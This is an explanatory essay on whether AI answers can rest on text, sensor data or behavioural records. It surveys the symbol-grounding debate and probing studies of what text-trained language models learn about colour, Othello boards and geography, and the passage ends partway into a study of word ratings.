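# Documents, sensors and observed behaviour as grounds for AI answers, and the limits of learning from text

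## What an AI answer can rest on

An AI system can base its answers about the world on what people have written, on measurements from instruments, or on records of what people do. It can use any of the three to answer "How long did this person sleep last night?", but the answers differ.

In an invented example, a person puts their phone down at 22:50, turns off the light at 23:00 and falls asleep at 23:40. They lie awake from 03:00 to 03:30, wake for good at 06:50 and pick up the phone at 07:05. They have slept for six hours and forty minutes.

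A sleep textbook would give a general recommendation for adults, typically at least seven hours, but nothing about this person. The person's diary entry reads "light out at eleven, up at seven, woke once", and a reader would work out a little under eight hours of sleep. A wristband registers movement, and its software counts long stillness as sleep. The software logs seven hours and twenty-five minutes, because the person lay still from 23:15 and hardly moved during the half-hour awake. The phone log shows eight hours and fifteen minutes without a touch.

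The diary, the wristband and the phone log all overestimate sleep for much the same reason: each counts time spent lying quietly in the dark as sleep. Averaging them would not remove that error. A sleep laboratory would give a more accurate figure. Technicians there record brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, and score each thirty-second stretch as waking or as a stage of sleep. Their figure also depends on a scoring rule that people had to agree on.

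### How a language model stores and uses information

Systems that answer in sentences mostly run on a large language model, a program that continues text. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a transformer as reading tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicting the next one.

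During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. For example, if the text so far is "adults need at least seven" and the next word is "hours", a model that gave "hours" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.9 receives 0.11. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Truth affects the penalty only indirectly, so a model that correctly predicts a popular falsehood also receives a low penalty.

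A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. They hold a great deal of general knowledge, but it is blended together, so the model can't look up the original passage in them and often has no date for what it learned. Anything else the model uses must come through the context window, which is the text and other input it can take into account while it answers. This window can be long. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026.

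After the first round of training, developers also change the parameters by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This is a large part of how a text predictor becomes an assistant. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model before Fable 5.2, describes pretraining on a broad mix of data, followed by post-training and fine-tuning toward the behaviour Anthropic wants.

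An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, passage or picture. Items with similar meanings or uses get similar lists. A search program that compares embeddings can match the query "trouble sleeping" to a diary entry that reads "lay awake till two", even though they share no words. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection for passages, often by comparing embeddings, and places them in the context window for the model to answer from.

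For the sleep question, the model can give the textbook's answer from its parameters. It can use the diary, the wristband record and the phone log only if they are in the context window, because its training ended months ago and can't include data from last night.

### Three paths from event to answer

Written evidence travels furthest before it reaches the user:

event → observer → writer → selection → training or retrieval → answer

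The observer can misperceive, and sleepers are unusually poor at judging when they fell asleep. The writer then leaves out most of what happened. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that human speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, while the senses take in about a billion. Writers keep what seems worth telling, which produces reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Wording is also imprecise. "Woke once" can mean a minute awake or an hour, and Xie and Alanwar report a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", with each speaker assuming that the others shared their own.

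Only some writing is selected for training. Anthropic states that its crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, does not open pages behind a password or a sign-in. OpenAI describes similar limits in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure on a standard European Union form, and says it also filtered what it crawled for quality and safety. A public web page about sleep can therefore end up in the training data, but a private diary normally cannot unless its owner hands it over.

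Information then reaches the model through training or retrieval, and either can introduce errors. In training, the model may replace a rare fact with a more common pattern, and its training data ends at a cutoff date, which for Claude Fable 5.1 is June 2026. Retrieval can fetch the wrong passage, such as last Tuesday's diary entry when the question is about another day. At the final step, the model may claim more than its evidence supports, or fill a gap with something plausible, which is called hallucination.

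Some training text does not originate with someone who observed what it describes. OpenAI lists three of its earlier models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, among the producers of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. Such text can be accurate and useful, especially where a program or a person checks it, but a model's sentence about sleep adds no new observation of sleep to the evidence.

An instrument cuts out the human witness:

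event → physical signal → calibration → record → answer

Sensor data are readings that an instrument produces by physically interacting with what it measures, such as images, temperatures or pulse. Errors can first arise from the choice of signal. A wristband cannot measure sleep directly, so it measures movement as a proxy and records someone lying still but awake as asleep. Errors can also arise from calibration, which converts the signal into the quantity the user asked about. An engineer compares wristband readings with laboratory recordings of volunteers to decide how much stillness to count as sleep. If the volunteers all slept soundly, the rule will be wrong for someone who lies awake for hours.

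A sleep tracker's record can be wrong or incomplete because the battery died, the clock was set to the wrong time zone, or the nightly total leaves out a half-hour spent awake at 3 a.m. Even when the record is accurate, a model will give a wrong answer if it treats "time at rest" as "time asleep".

Behavioural data, records of what people did as opposed to what they said, begin inside the person:

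motive → action → log → inference → answer

People put a phone down because they feel sleepy, the battery has died or a film has started, so an analyst working back from the logged action can choose the wrong explanation. The log may miss actions (the person went on reading on a tablet) or credit them to the wrong person (a partner picked up the phone to check the time). The answer can also claim more than the inference supports, for example by turning eight hours without activity on one phone into a conclusion about the owner's health.

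The paths also differ in how easily a user can spot a fault. A user can see where data is missing from a wristband record, but a collection of text doesn't show which facts nobody wrote down, and the model can still produce a fluent answer without them.

### Testimony, observation and two senses of "grounding"

Philosophers distinguish what a person learns by observation from what they learn by testimony, meaning someone else's statement. The diary is testimony, and the wristband reading is observation through an instrument. Philosophers disagree about what entitles anyone to believe a witness. David Hume argued in 1748 that trust in testimony must rest on experience of how well such reports have matched the facts. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that trust is the natural default until there is reason for doubt. Hume's standard suits AI answers better, because Reid relied on a human disposition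 to speak the truth, and training on next-token prediction does not by itself produce that disposition. Testimony and observation are also harder to separate in practice, since the owner of a wristband takes the manufacturer's word for its calibration.

Writers on AI use "grounding" in two senses. Grounding an answer means tying it to evidence outside the model's parameters, such as a document, a sensor reading or a behaviour log. Symbol grounding is the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. To illustrate this connection, the computer scientist Casey Kennington asks his students what the word "red" means. They answer with colour categories, wavelengths and the cells of the eye, but a child can pick out red things without knowing about any of these. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) argues that people learn the word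 through experience with things that others call red.

An answer can have one sort of grounding without the other. A person who knows what "sleep" means still gives an ungrounded answer when guessing that a stranger slept seven hours. If a model copies 7 h 25 min from the wristband record, its answer is grounded whether or not its words have meaning, which is disputed. From here on, "grounding" on its own refers to the answer.

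### What today's models learn from

Much of the argument about text assumes a text-trained model, one whose knowledge of the world comes only or mainly from predicting written language. The philosopher David Chalmers (2023) distinguishes two kinds of model in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, slides for a debate at New York University. Pure language models take in and put out text, while multimodal models also process "quasi-sensory inputs" such as images and audio. The leading models of 2026 are multimodal, though to different degrees.

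OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest brackets on the reporting form, so the actual amounts could be far larger. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, gives the same brackets for text and images and marks audio and video "not applicable". Google trained Gemini Omni Flash, a model that generates video, on text, images, audio and video, according to its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*.

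These models are replaced quickly, but the way they are trained changes less. OpenAI states that its data disclosures also apply to later releases in GPT-6 Astra's lifecycle. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between Anthropic's account of how it trained its November 2026 models and its accounts for earlier models.

Language still plays a large part in the material that is not text. OpenAI says it represented the audio and video partly through transcripts, captions or metadata, and it describes the whole collection as designed for a model that outputs text. Google annotated its audio and video with text captions at several levels of detail. A transcript of a conversation leaves out nonverbal signs such as a yawn. Xie and Alanwar explain that when pictures and sound do go in directly, most multimodal systems first convert them into tokens, which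 a language model processes along with the words.

A photograph is a sensor reading, since a camera measured the light. Training on a billion photographs gives a model evidence about shapes, colours and layouts that no writer had to describe. But people chose what to photograph and which pictures to publish, so the images are selected much as text is. Sensor readings that would answer the sleep question are harder to find. The European form has a row for other types of data, where a developer could list pulse or movement records, but OpenAI and Anthropic both marked it as not applicable.

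Reinforcement learning moves models further from plain text prediction. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader runs a program to see whether it works, or compares a sum with the known result, the score carries information about success that the model could not get by imitating what people wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's reasoning to this method and says it teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The card's account of training does not specify which results OpenAI checks or what it checks them against.

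Other scores come from people. Anthropic lists "preference data" among the material for reinforcement learning, and it pays workers for preference selection, which commonly means picking the better of two answers. These choices are behavioural data, but they record only which answer a person favoured. A rater who has never met the sleeper cannot know whether "seven hours" was right.

A model trained only on text is therefore a useful limiting case, because it shows what writing alone can contribute. That contribution is still very large. Xie and Alanwar estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty, three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model receives in training.

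### Five kinds of claim

Whether a source is good enough depends on the claim it has to support. The need for adults to sleep at least seven hours is a general fact that concerns many people and changes slowly. Researchers have written it down many times, so readers and models can compare their accounts. A particular person's six hours and forty minutes of sleep last night is a fact about one place and moment. Usually nobody writes such facts down, so an answer has to rely on a person or an instrument that was there.

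Facts about people's behaviour fall between these two. To find out how many residents of a town use their phones after midnight, an analyst can count logged actions or ask the residents and count their replies. The two totals may differ, because residents forget or don't answer quite truthfully, and logs cover only the devices that keep them.

What people want is harder to establish, since no log records it directly. For example, someone might tell a friend that she wants eight hours of sleep, then scroll on her phone until one in the morning. Her remark expresses a stated preference, which is what a person says they want or would choose. Her scrolling suggests a conflicting revealed preference, which is what a person's choices suggest they want. But the log would look the same whether she really prefers the phone or has a habit she would gladly lose.

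Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because measurements alone cannot settle them. Suppose someone claims that an employer ought not to set shifts that leave workers five hours for sleep. Wristbands could measure how long the workers slept, and accident records could show what happened the next day, but neither could show whether the employer ought to set such shifts. Writing about work and fairness has plenty to offer on that question, but it records what people have believed and argued, and they have not all agreed.

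## Deciding whether text alone can carry knowledge of the world

Sceptics about text-trained models argue that words get their meaning from a connection to things in the world, and that text contains only words, so nobody could learn meaning from text. The connection they say is missing is called symbol grounding. The argument is older than language models, and its three best-known versions rest on different premises. Researchers are divided over it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

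### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. The replies look fluent to someone who reads Chinese, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand language merely by running a program, since it also follows rules about shapes.

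Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the room does. Critics reply that understanding might belong to the whole arrangement of person, rules and notes. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese. The thought experiment can't settle these differing intuitions, partly because Searle doesn't explain what he means by "understanding", as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. If Searle's argument works, it applies to a robot with cameras as well as to a program that handles only text, because the camera's signals reach the program as more patterns to process.

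In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine can mean anything without a person to interpret them, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. He imagined a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more strings of characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a horse or a colour. Harnad's premise is that links between symbols, however many, cannot fix what any one of them stands for.

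Harnad was writing about older AI programs, in which programmers picked arbitrary symbols and wrote explicit rules for them. A language model's embeddings reflect how people use words, so they are not arbitrary. The model also learns from stories, recipes and arguments, which contain far more than a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's problem remains, because an embedding for "horse" that lies close to the one for "saddle" is related only to other embeddings.

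Harnad also remains unconvinced that chatbots can learn about the world from text alone. Writing as SH in *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?*, he holds that learners must begin with direct contact with things, as two-year-olds do when they learn to tell kinds of things apart and then name them. In his view, learners can then get a great deal from text, because verbal descriptions can teach them new words as long as they already know the words in the description.

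Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They imagined an octopus on the sea floor that taps a cable carrying a conversation between two people on land. The octopus becomes so good at predicting the messages that it might try to take one speaker's place. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who dispute the argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, describe the octopus as able to use "coconut" correctly in conversation but unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Knowing which words occur near "coconut" doesn't help, because the octopus has never encountered the things those words stand for either.

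Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form, the observable marks of language, "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of meaning, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. Nobody can observe that relation in the marks themselves, but people often infer what they can't observe from the traces it leaves. Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus does not prove that no learner could infer meaning this way.

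### What statements of equality can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, looked for a proof in simplified languages. They began with an objection that Bender and Koller had raised to their own view. To check that their code works, programmers write assertions, which are lines stating that two expressions have the same value. Someone who reads many lines such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` gets evidence of what `x = 3` does, because programmers mostly write assertions that hold. English has similar statements, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

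Merrill and colleagues gave the learner ideal conditions. It can ask an oracle, a source that never errs, whether expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ, meaning the text around them:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must store a representation of each expression. The learner has emulated the language if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can use these representations to determine whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both are valid.

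Their first theorem states that this is always possible for a language with strong transparency, in which an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs. Sums of plain numbers have this property, since 2+6 is 8 whatever surrounds it. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the target expression, and stores the position of the first match.

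A toy language with five expressions, ordered 4, 6, 2+2, 2+4, 3+3, shows the procedure. The learner does not know what any of these marks mean.

| Target expression | Oracle's answers | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | equals 4 | 1 |
| 6 | differs from 4, equals 6 | 2 |
| 2+2 | equals 4 | 1 |
| 2+4 | differs from 4, equals 6 | 2 |
| 3+3 | differs from 4, equals 6 | 2 |

The second program can determine from the labels alone that 2+4 and 3+3 have the same value and that 2+2 has a different one, but not that label 2 stands for the number six. The oracle would have given the same answers if 6, 2+4 and 3+3 were three names for Venus, and 4 and 2+2 were two names for Mars. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a matter of identifying objects in the world, a system that has only text cannot have it in any direct sense. Even their positive result therefore leaves Harnad's question open.

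The procedure stores one label per expression, so it fails when an expression can have several values. In Python, `x` may be 2 in one program and 9 in another. In English, what "she", "here" and "last night" refer to also varies with context. Strong transparency excludes all of these, even a variable that a function uses only internally.

The second theorem shows that storing something richer than a single label doesn't always work either. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages that differ only in a hidden threshold, M. Each program contains a number n and a function, `leq()`, that returns True if n is less than M and False otherwise. The learner has to work out when `leq()` and `True` have the same value. Suppose it tests n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and they match each time. M could be infinite, so that they always match, or it could be 1,000,001, so that they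 stop matching at n = 1,000,001. No finite series of tests can rule out a threshold just above the largest number tried.

The proof is sound but narrow. A learner that knew M in advance would have no trouble. If n had an upper limit, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of one million. The definition of emulation also treats a single mistake in any context as failure, and no human speaker would pass that test. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code, since the value of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Real text also lacks an oracle and contains false statements. They show that assertions are not always enough, but not how close a learner can get in practice.

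### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the octopus argument's underlying assumption, that reference determines meaning. "Justice" is meaningful but refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist. Their best example is a postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, sell stamps that exist only online, or require stamps larger than a house for very large packages. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possible stamps, so knowing it can't consist of connecting it to particular objects. People who know the word know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. So when credit cards arrived, it was immediately obvious that they could be used to buy stamps.

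In conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning comes from its relations to other concepts. Similarly, most people who use the physics equation f = m·a can say little about what force or mass ultimately is, yet they understand how the terms constrain one another.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of these relations because human concepts produced it. A learner can work back from the words to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite a mathematical result from 1980 showing that the geometry of a many-dimensional system can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of one changing quantity. Another of their examples is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves a correctly placed gap for a zinc ion, although it was never shown one. This shows that a network can infer something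 hidden, but it supports their claim about text less than it seems to, because AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures.

The reply is convincing for words such as "contract" and "prime number", where the relations are most of what there is to know. It is less convincing for "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks part of that concept, including what a coconut looks like, and they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

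They go too far when they add that the right relations allow a speaker to determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows the chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences from the word "water" but refer to different liquids. Similarly, the relations among the labels in the toy language don't determine whether the labels refer to planets or numbers.

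### Reference through other people

A word's history might settle what it refers to, even if its relations to other words don't. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two sources of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In one case, ants happen to trace it in the sand, and in the other, a logic student sends it as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but the student has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved incompleteness.

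Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was false. His one substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel better. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. If he didn't refer to Peano, he couldn't be wrong about him. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can point at an elm and wrongly call it a beech. The word "beech" still refers to beeches when they use it, because other people can tell the two trees apart.

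Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text consists of words with histories of this kind, not bare shapes. On this view, the octopus's failure to recognise a coconut proves little, since plenty of people couldn't recognise a beech. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through messages on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that he meant it.

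The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community whose words it uses. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it does not. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do, and the paper argues that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds of intention. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that young children refer to things without thinking about speech communities, so an implicit intention to follow common usage should be enough. They leave open whether models have such an intention. There is no agreed test for it, and this part of the dispute is unresolved for now.

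Coelho Mollo and Millière try to do without intentions. They separate five things that writers have called grounding and argue that only one matters here, the connection between a representation and what it refers to. In a later summary for the Brains Blog, they set two conditions for this connection. First, a state inside the system must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain. Text provides such a chain because the people who wrote it live in the world. Second, evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because carrying that information was useful.

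Fine-tuning is their main example of the second condition. If developers reward factual accuracy, training favours internal states that track the facts. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone can be enough in narrow domains. A model that predicts the legal moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the board, and experiments on models' internal representations indicate that some models do. On this account, cameras and bodies are not necessary, and they are not sufficient either, because a model that receives images may have learned only patterns among pixels.

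The fine-tuning argument depends on how well answers are scored. Where raters can't check an answer, training may favour states that track the raters' beliefs as readily as states that track facts. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers for successful behaviour. That would be a problem for a theory of understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a system can represent things, which they think requires neither a mind nor understanding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference is the right target but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

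### What senses add

Chalmers's answer depends on the subject matter. He starts from Avicenna's floating man, an eleventh-century thought experiment about someone who comes into existence suspended in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own limbs. Avicenna held that the man would still know he existed. Chalmers argues by analogy that an AI system without senses could think about itself, mathematics, logic and hypotheses about the outside world, but could have only a partial understanding of redness or of how to ride a bicycle.

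In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) calls beings that think without any senses "pure thinkers". He holds that their thoughts can be true or false, whereas Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to content that makes a claim about the world.

Evidence from people fits this division. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and that their knowledge matches sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. They argue that text conveys how concepts relate, while the senses supply the perceived content. A model without sensors has to infer that content from related concepts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues from gaps like this that systems should be trained on video.

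Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, questions whether reading and sensing are sharply distinct. Animals perceive objects indirectly, through signals such as light, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. Yetman argues that human writing also carries enough information about the world to serve as such a signal, and that recent language models are suitably receptive to it. He concludes that symbol grounding is possible without images or sound, but does not conclude that models perceive.

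Comparing text to light works well for what writing can carry, but less well for timing. When somebody cracks a coconut open, the light from it changes immediately, but the text about it doesn't change until somebody writes a new sentence.

### Borrowed meaning and feedback

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, but do not solve it, by exploiting content that people have already connected to the world. A person can learn about snow by reading about it or by going to look at it, but a model trained only on text can learn about it only from what has been written.

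They turn this into a standard for answers. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally informed reader could draw from reliable content, and P_AI(h) the set of claims in the model's answer. The answer is sound if P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), that is, if such a reader could have drawn every claim in it. Any extra claim is a hallucination, even if it is true. A sound answer can still be false if the content was wrong.

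The standard becomes stricter when different situations produce the same prompt. Suppose two people type "How long did I sleep last night?" One person's diary supports just under seven hours and the other's supports eight, but neither diary is in the prompt. The model's answer is safe only if both diaries support it. "Less than nine hours" meets that standard but is of little use. Adding the right diary to the prompt removes the ambiguity.

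Whether borrowed reference solves the problem depends partly on what "solve" means. People also borrow reference for most of the names they know. Nobody alive today has met Peano, for example, so if borrowing only avoids the problem, people avoid it too. The practical difference is that people can check some of what they have borrowed, while a text-trained model that only continues text can't check any of it.

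Such checks may not require a body. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define intelligence as having four properties, which are motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no symbol grounding, as the success of language models shows, but the other three need an environment with consistent rules where an agent can act and find out which results are better. That environment can be digital. In their example, an agent trying to earn money online might sell code fixes or small software tools, see which pays, and change its plan.

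The conclusion follows largely from the definition, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to a different one. They also allow that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. But the point about feedback doesn't depend on any definition. An agent learns of a failed payment through text, but that text describes what happened after the agent acted, which the agent could not have learned from any collection of old documents.

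### What the dispute decides in practice

The philosophical dispute matters most to someone choosing a source when the question is about how something looks, feels or moves. If Chalmers is right, a text-trained model has only a partial grasp of such things. When it describes a mattress as firm but comfortable, it may fairly summarize what reviewers wrote, but the buyer still has reason to try the mattress.

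For most other factual questions, the dispute makes little difference. Suppose a traveller asks whether the footbridge beside a station is open. The model has read about the bridge in local news and on walking sites, and it answers that the bridge is open, but workers closed it this morning. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, the answer refers to the right bridge even though it is false. Reference requires so little knowledge that Luke could refer with a single false sentence.

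*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that mean nothing in themselves. For example, if a sensor on a gate records "closed" and a model passes the reading on, a traveller learns that the gate is closed, whichever theory of meaning is correct.

A better test of an answer is whether it would have been different if the fact had been different. If adults needed only five hours of sleep, researchers would have reported that, and a model trained on their work would probably give that figure. But the model was trained before the workers shut the gate this morning, so its training could not reflect the closure. The traveller needs an answer based on a current notice or a sensor reading from the gate.

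## Testing what a text-trained model has learned about the world

Experiments can partly settle how much an actual text-trained model has learned about colours, places or bodies, which the octopus argument cannot do. Researchers either look inside the model for a property they have measured independently, or compare the model's judgements with people's. Ellie Pavlick explains the reasoning in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*. If a text-trained model's concepts don't differ measurably from those of a system with senses, there is little basis for claiming that the senses matter to the question at hand.

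### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from another model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes an input. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model holds information about where cities are. She gives it the names of several thousand cities and records the activations for each, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. She then trains the probe on most of the cities, using their true latitudes as answers, and tests it on the rest. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

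predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The usual score is the share of variance explained. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average latitude.

A model can have thousands of activations per layer, so a probe may find weights that fit by luck. To check for this, the researcher shuffles the latitudes, so that Oslo might get Lima's, and trains a second probe. Any success the second probe has comes from the probe and not from the model. Selectivity is the first probe's score minus the second's, so scores of 0.80 on true latitudes and 0.05 on shuffled ones give a selectivity of 0.75. The same method works for any property with known answers, and researchers have tried it on moral concepts.

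### Colour

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models that had learned only from text. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. They also used each chip's position in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They represented "red" by putting the word into stock sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaging the activations.

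A linear probe reached a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, so the activations hold information about how colours look. But the same kind of probe scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on simple statistics about which words occur within one to three words of each colour name. Most of what the probe recovered was therefore available without a language model.

Abdou and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which requires no probe. They took the 18 most common colour names and calculated how similar each pair was, once from the model's activations and once from CIELAB. They then checked whether the two sets of similarities came in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

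τ = share of comparisons in the same order − share in the opposite order

BERT's best layer scored 0.24 with the stock sentences. Ignoring ties, this means BERT and CIELAB agreed on which of two colour pairs was more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An older set of word embeddings, fastText, scored 0.23. The match is weak but real, since it disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours.

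Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, which suggests that what a model learns about colour depends partly on how people talk about it.

### Board positions in Othello

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model on games of the board game Othello, written as the names of squares in the order of play. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, but learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so legality depends on whose disc is on each square. The researchers therefore trained probes to read the board from the model's activations, and non-linear probes succeeded.

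A probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to represent a different board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the representation affects what the model does.

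A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing from the model. Linear probes had done worse in that experiment because the researchers labelled each square black, white or empty. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and Nanda and colleagues showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a linear probe works well with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". They could also steer the model's moves by adding vectors to its activations.

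Later work has mostly strengthened the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a single-layer model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

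The Othello experiments show that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence can produce an internal representation of something the sequence never mentions. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because a complete list of moves determines the position exactly and a program can generate as many legal games as the training needs. Writing about the world, by contrast, omits most of what happened and includes mistakes.

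### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probing to test whether language models represent real geography. They gave Llama 2, a family of text models from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. Probes on the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variance for places around the world, but less than half for places within New York City. Probes could also recover dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had the basic ingredients of a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict how its surroundings will change.

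Two papers from 2026 offer a simpler explanation for much of this. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and words for times follow the same pattern. A learner can use these statistics to reconstruct a map, as a surveyor can from a table of distances. The paper proves that simple word embeddings trained on text with these statistics arrange months in a circle, years along a curved line and places on a curved sheet, and it finds similar shapes in large language models.

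*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows which words help predict a place's location. It uses static word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. Names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", and names of western places lie closer to American universities and cities. A place name's similarity to a single word can correlate with the place's coordinates at up to 0.45, although none of these words is a coordinate.

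The model still contains information about where places are, and may use it to answer "Is Leeds east of Los Angeles?" correctly. But a probe can recover longitude from spelling habits and university names, so its success doesn't show that the model could plan a journey. Gurnee and Tegmark's stronger conclusion needs evidence about what the model does with the coordinates.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

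Other researchers ask the model directly and compare its answers with people's. The largest such comparison involving the senses is in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025).

The human ratings came from two existing surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each word's concept through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. The surveys share 4,442 words. Xu and colleagues used 18 scales, of which seven were non-sensorimotor, six sensory and five motor.

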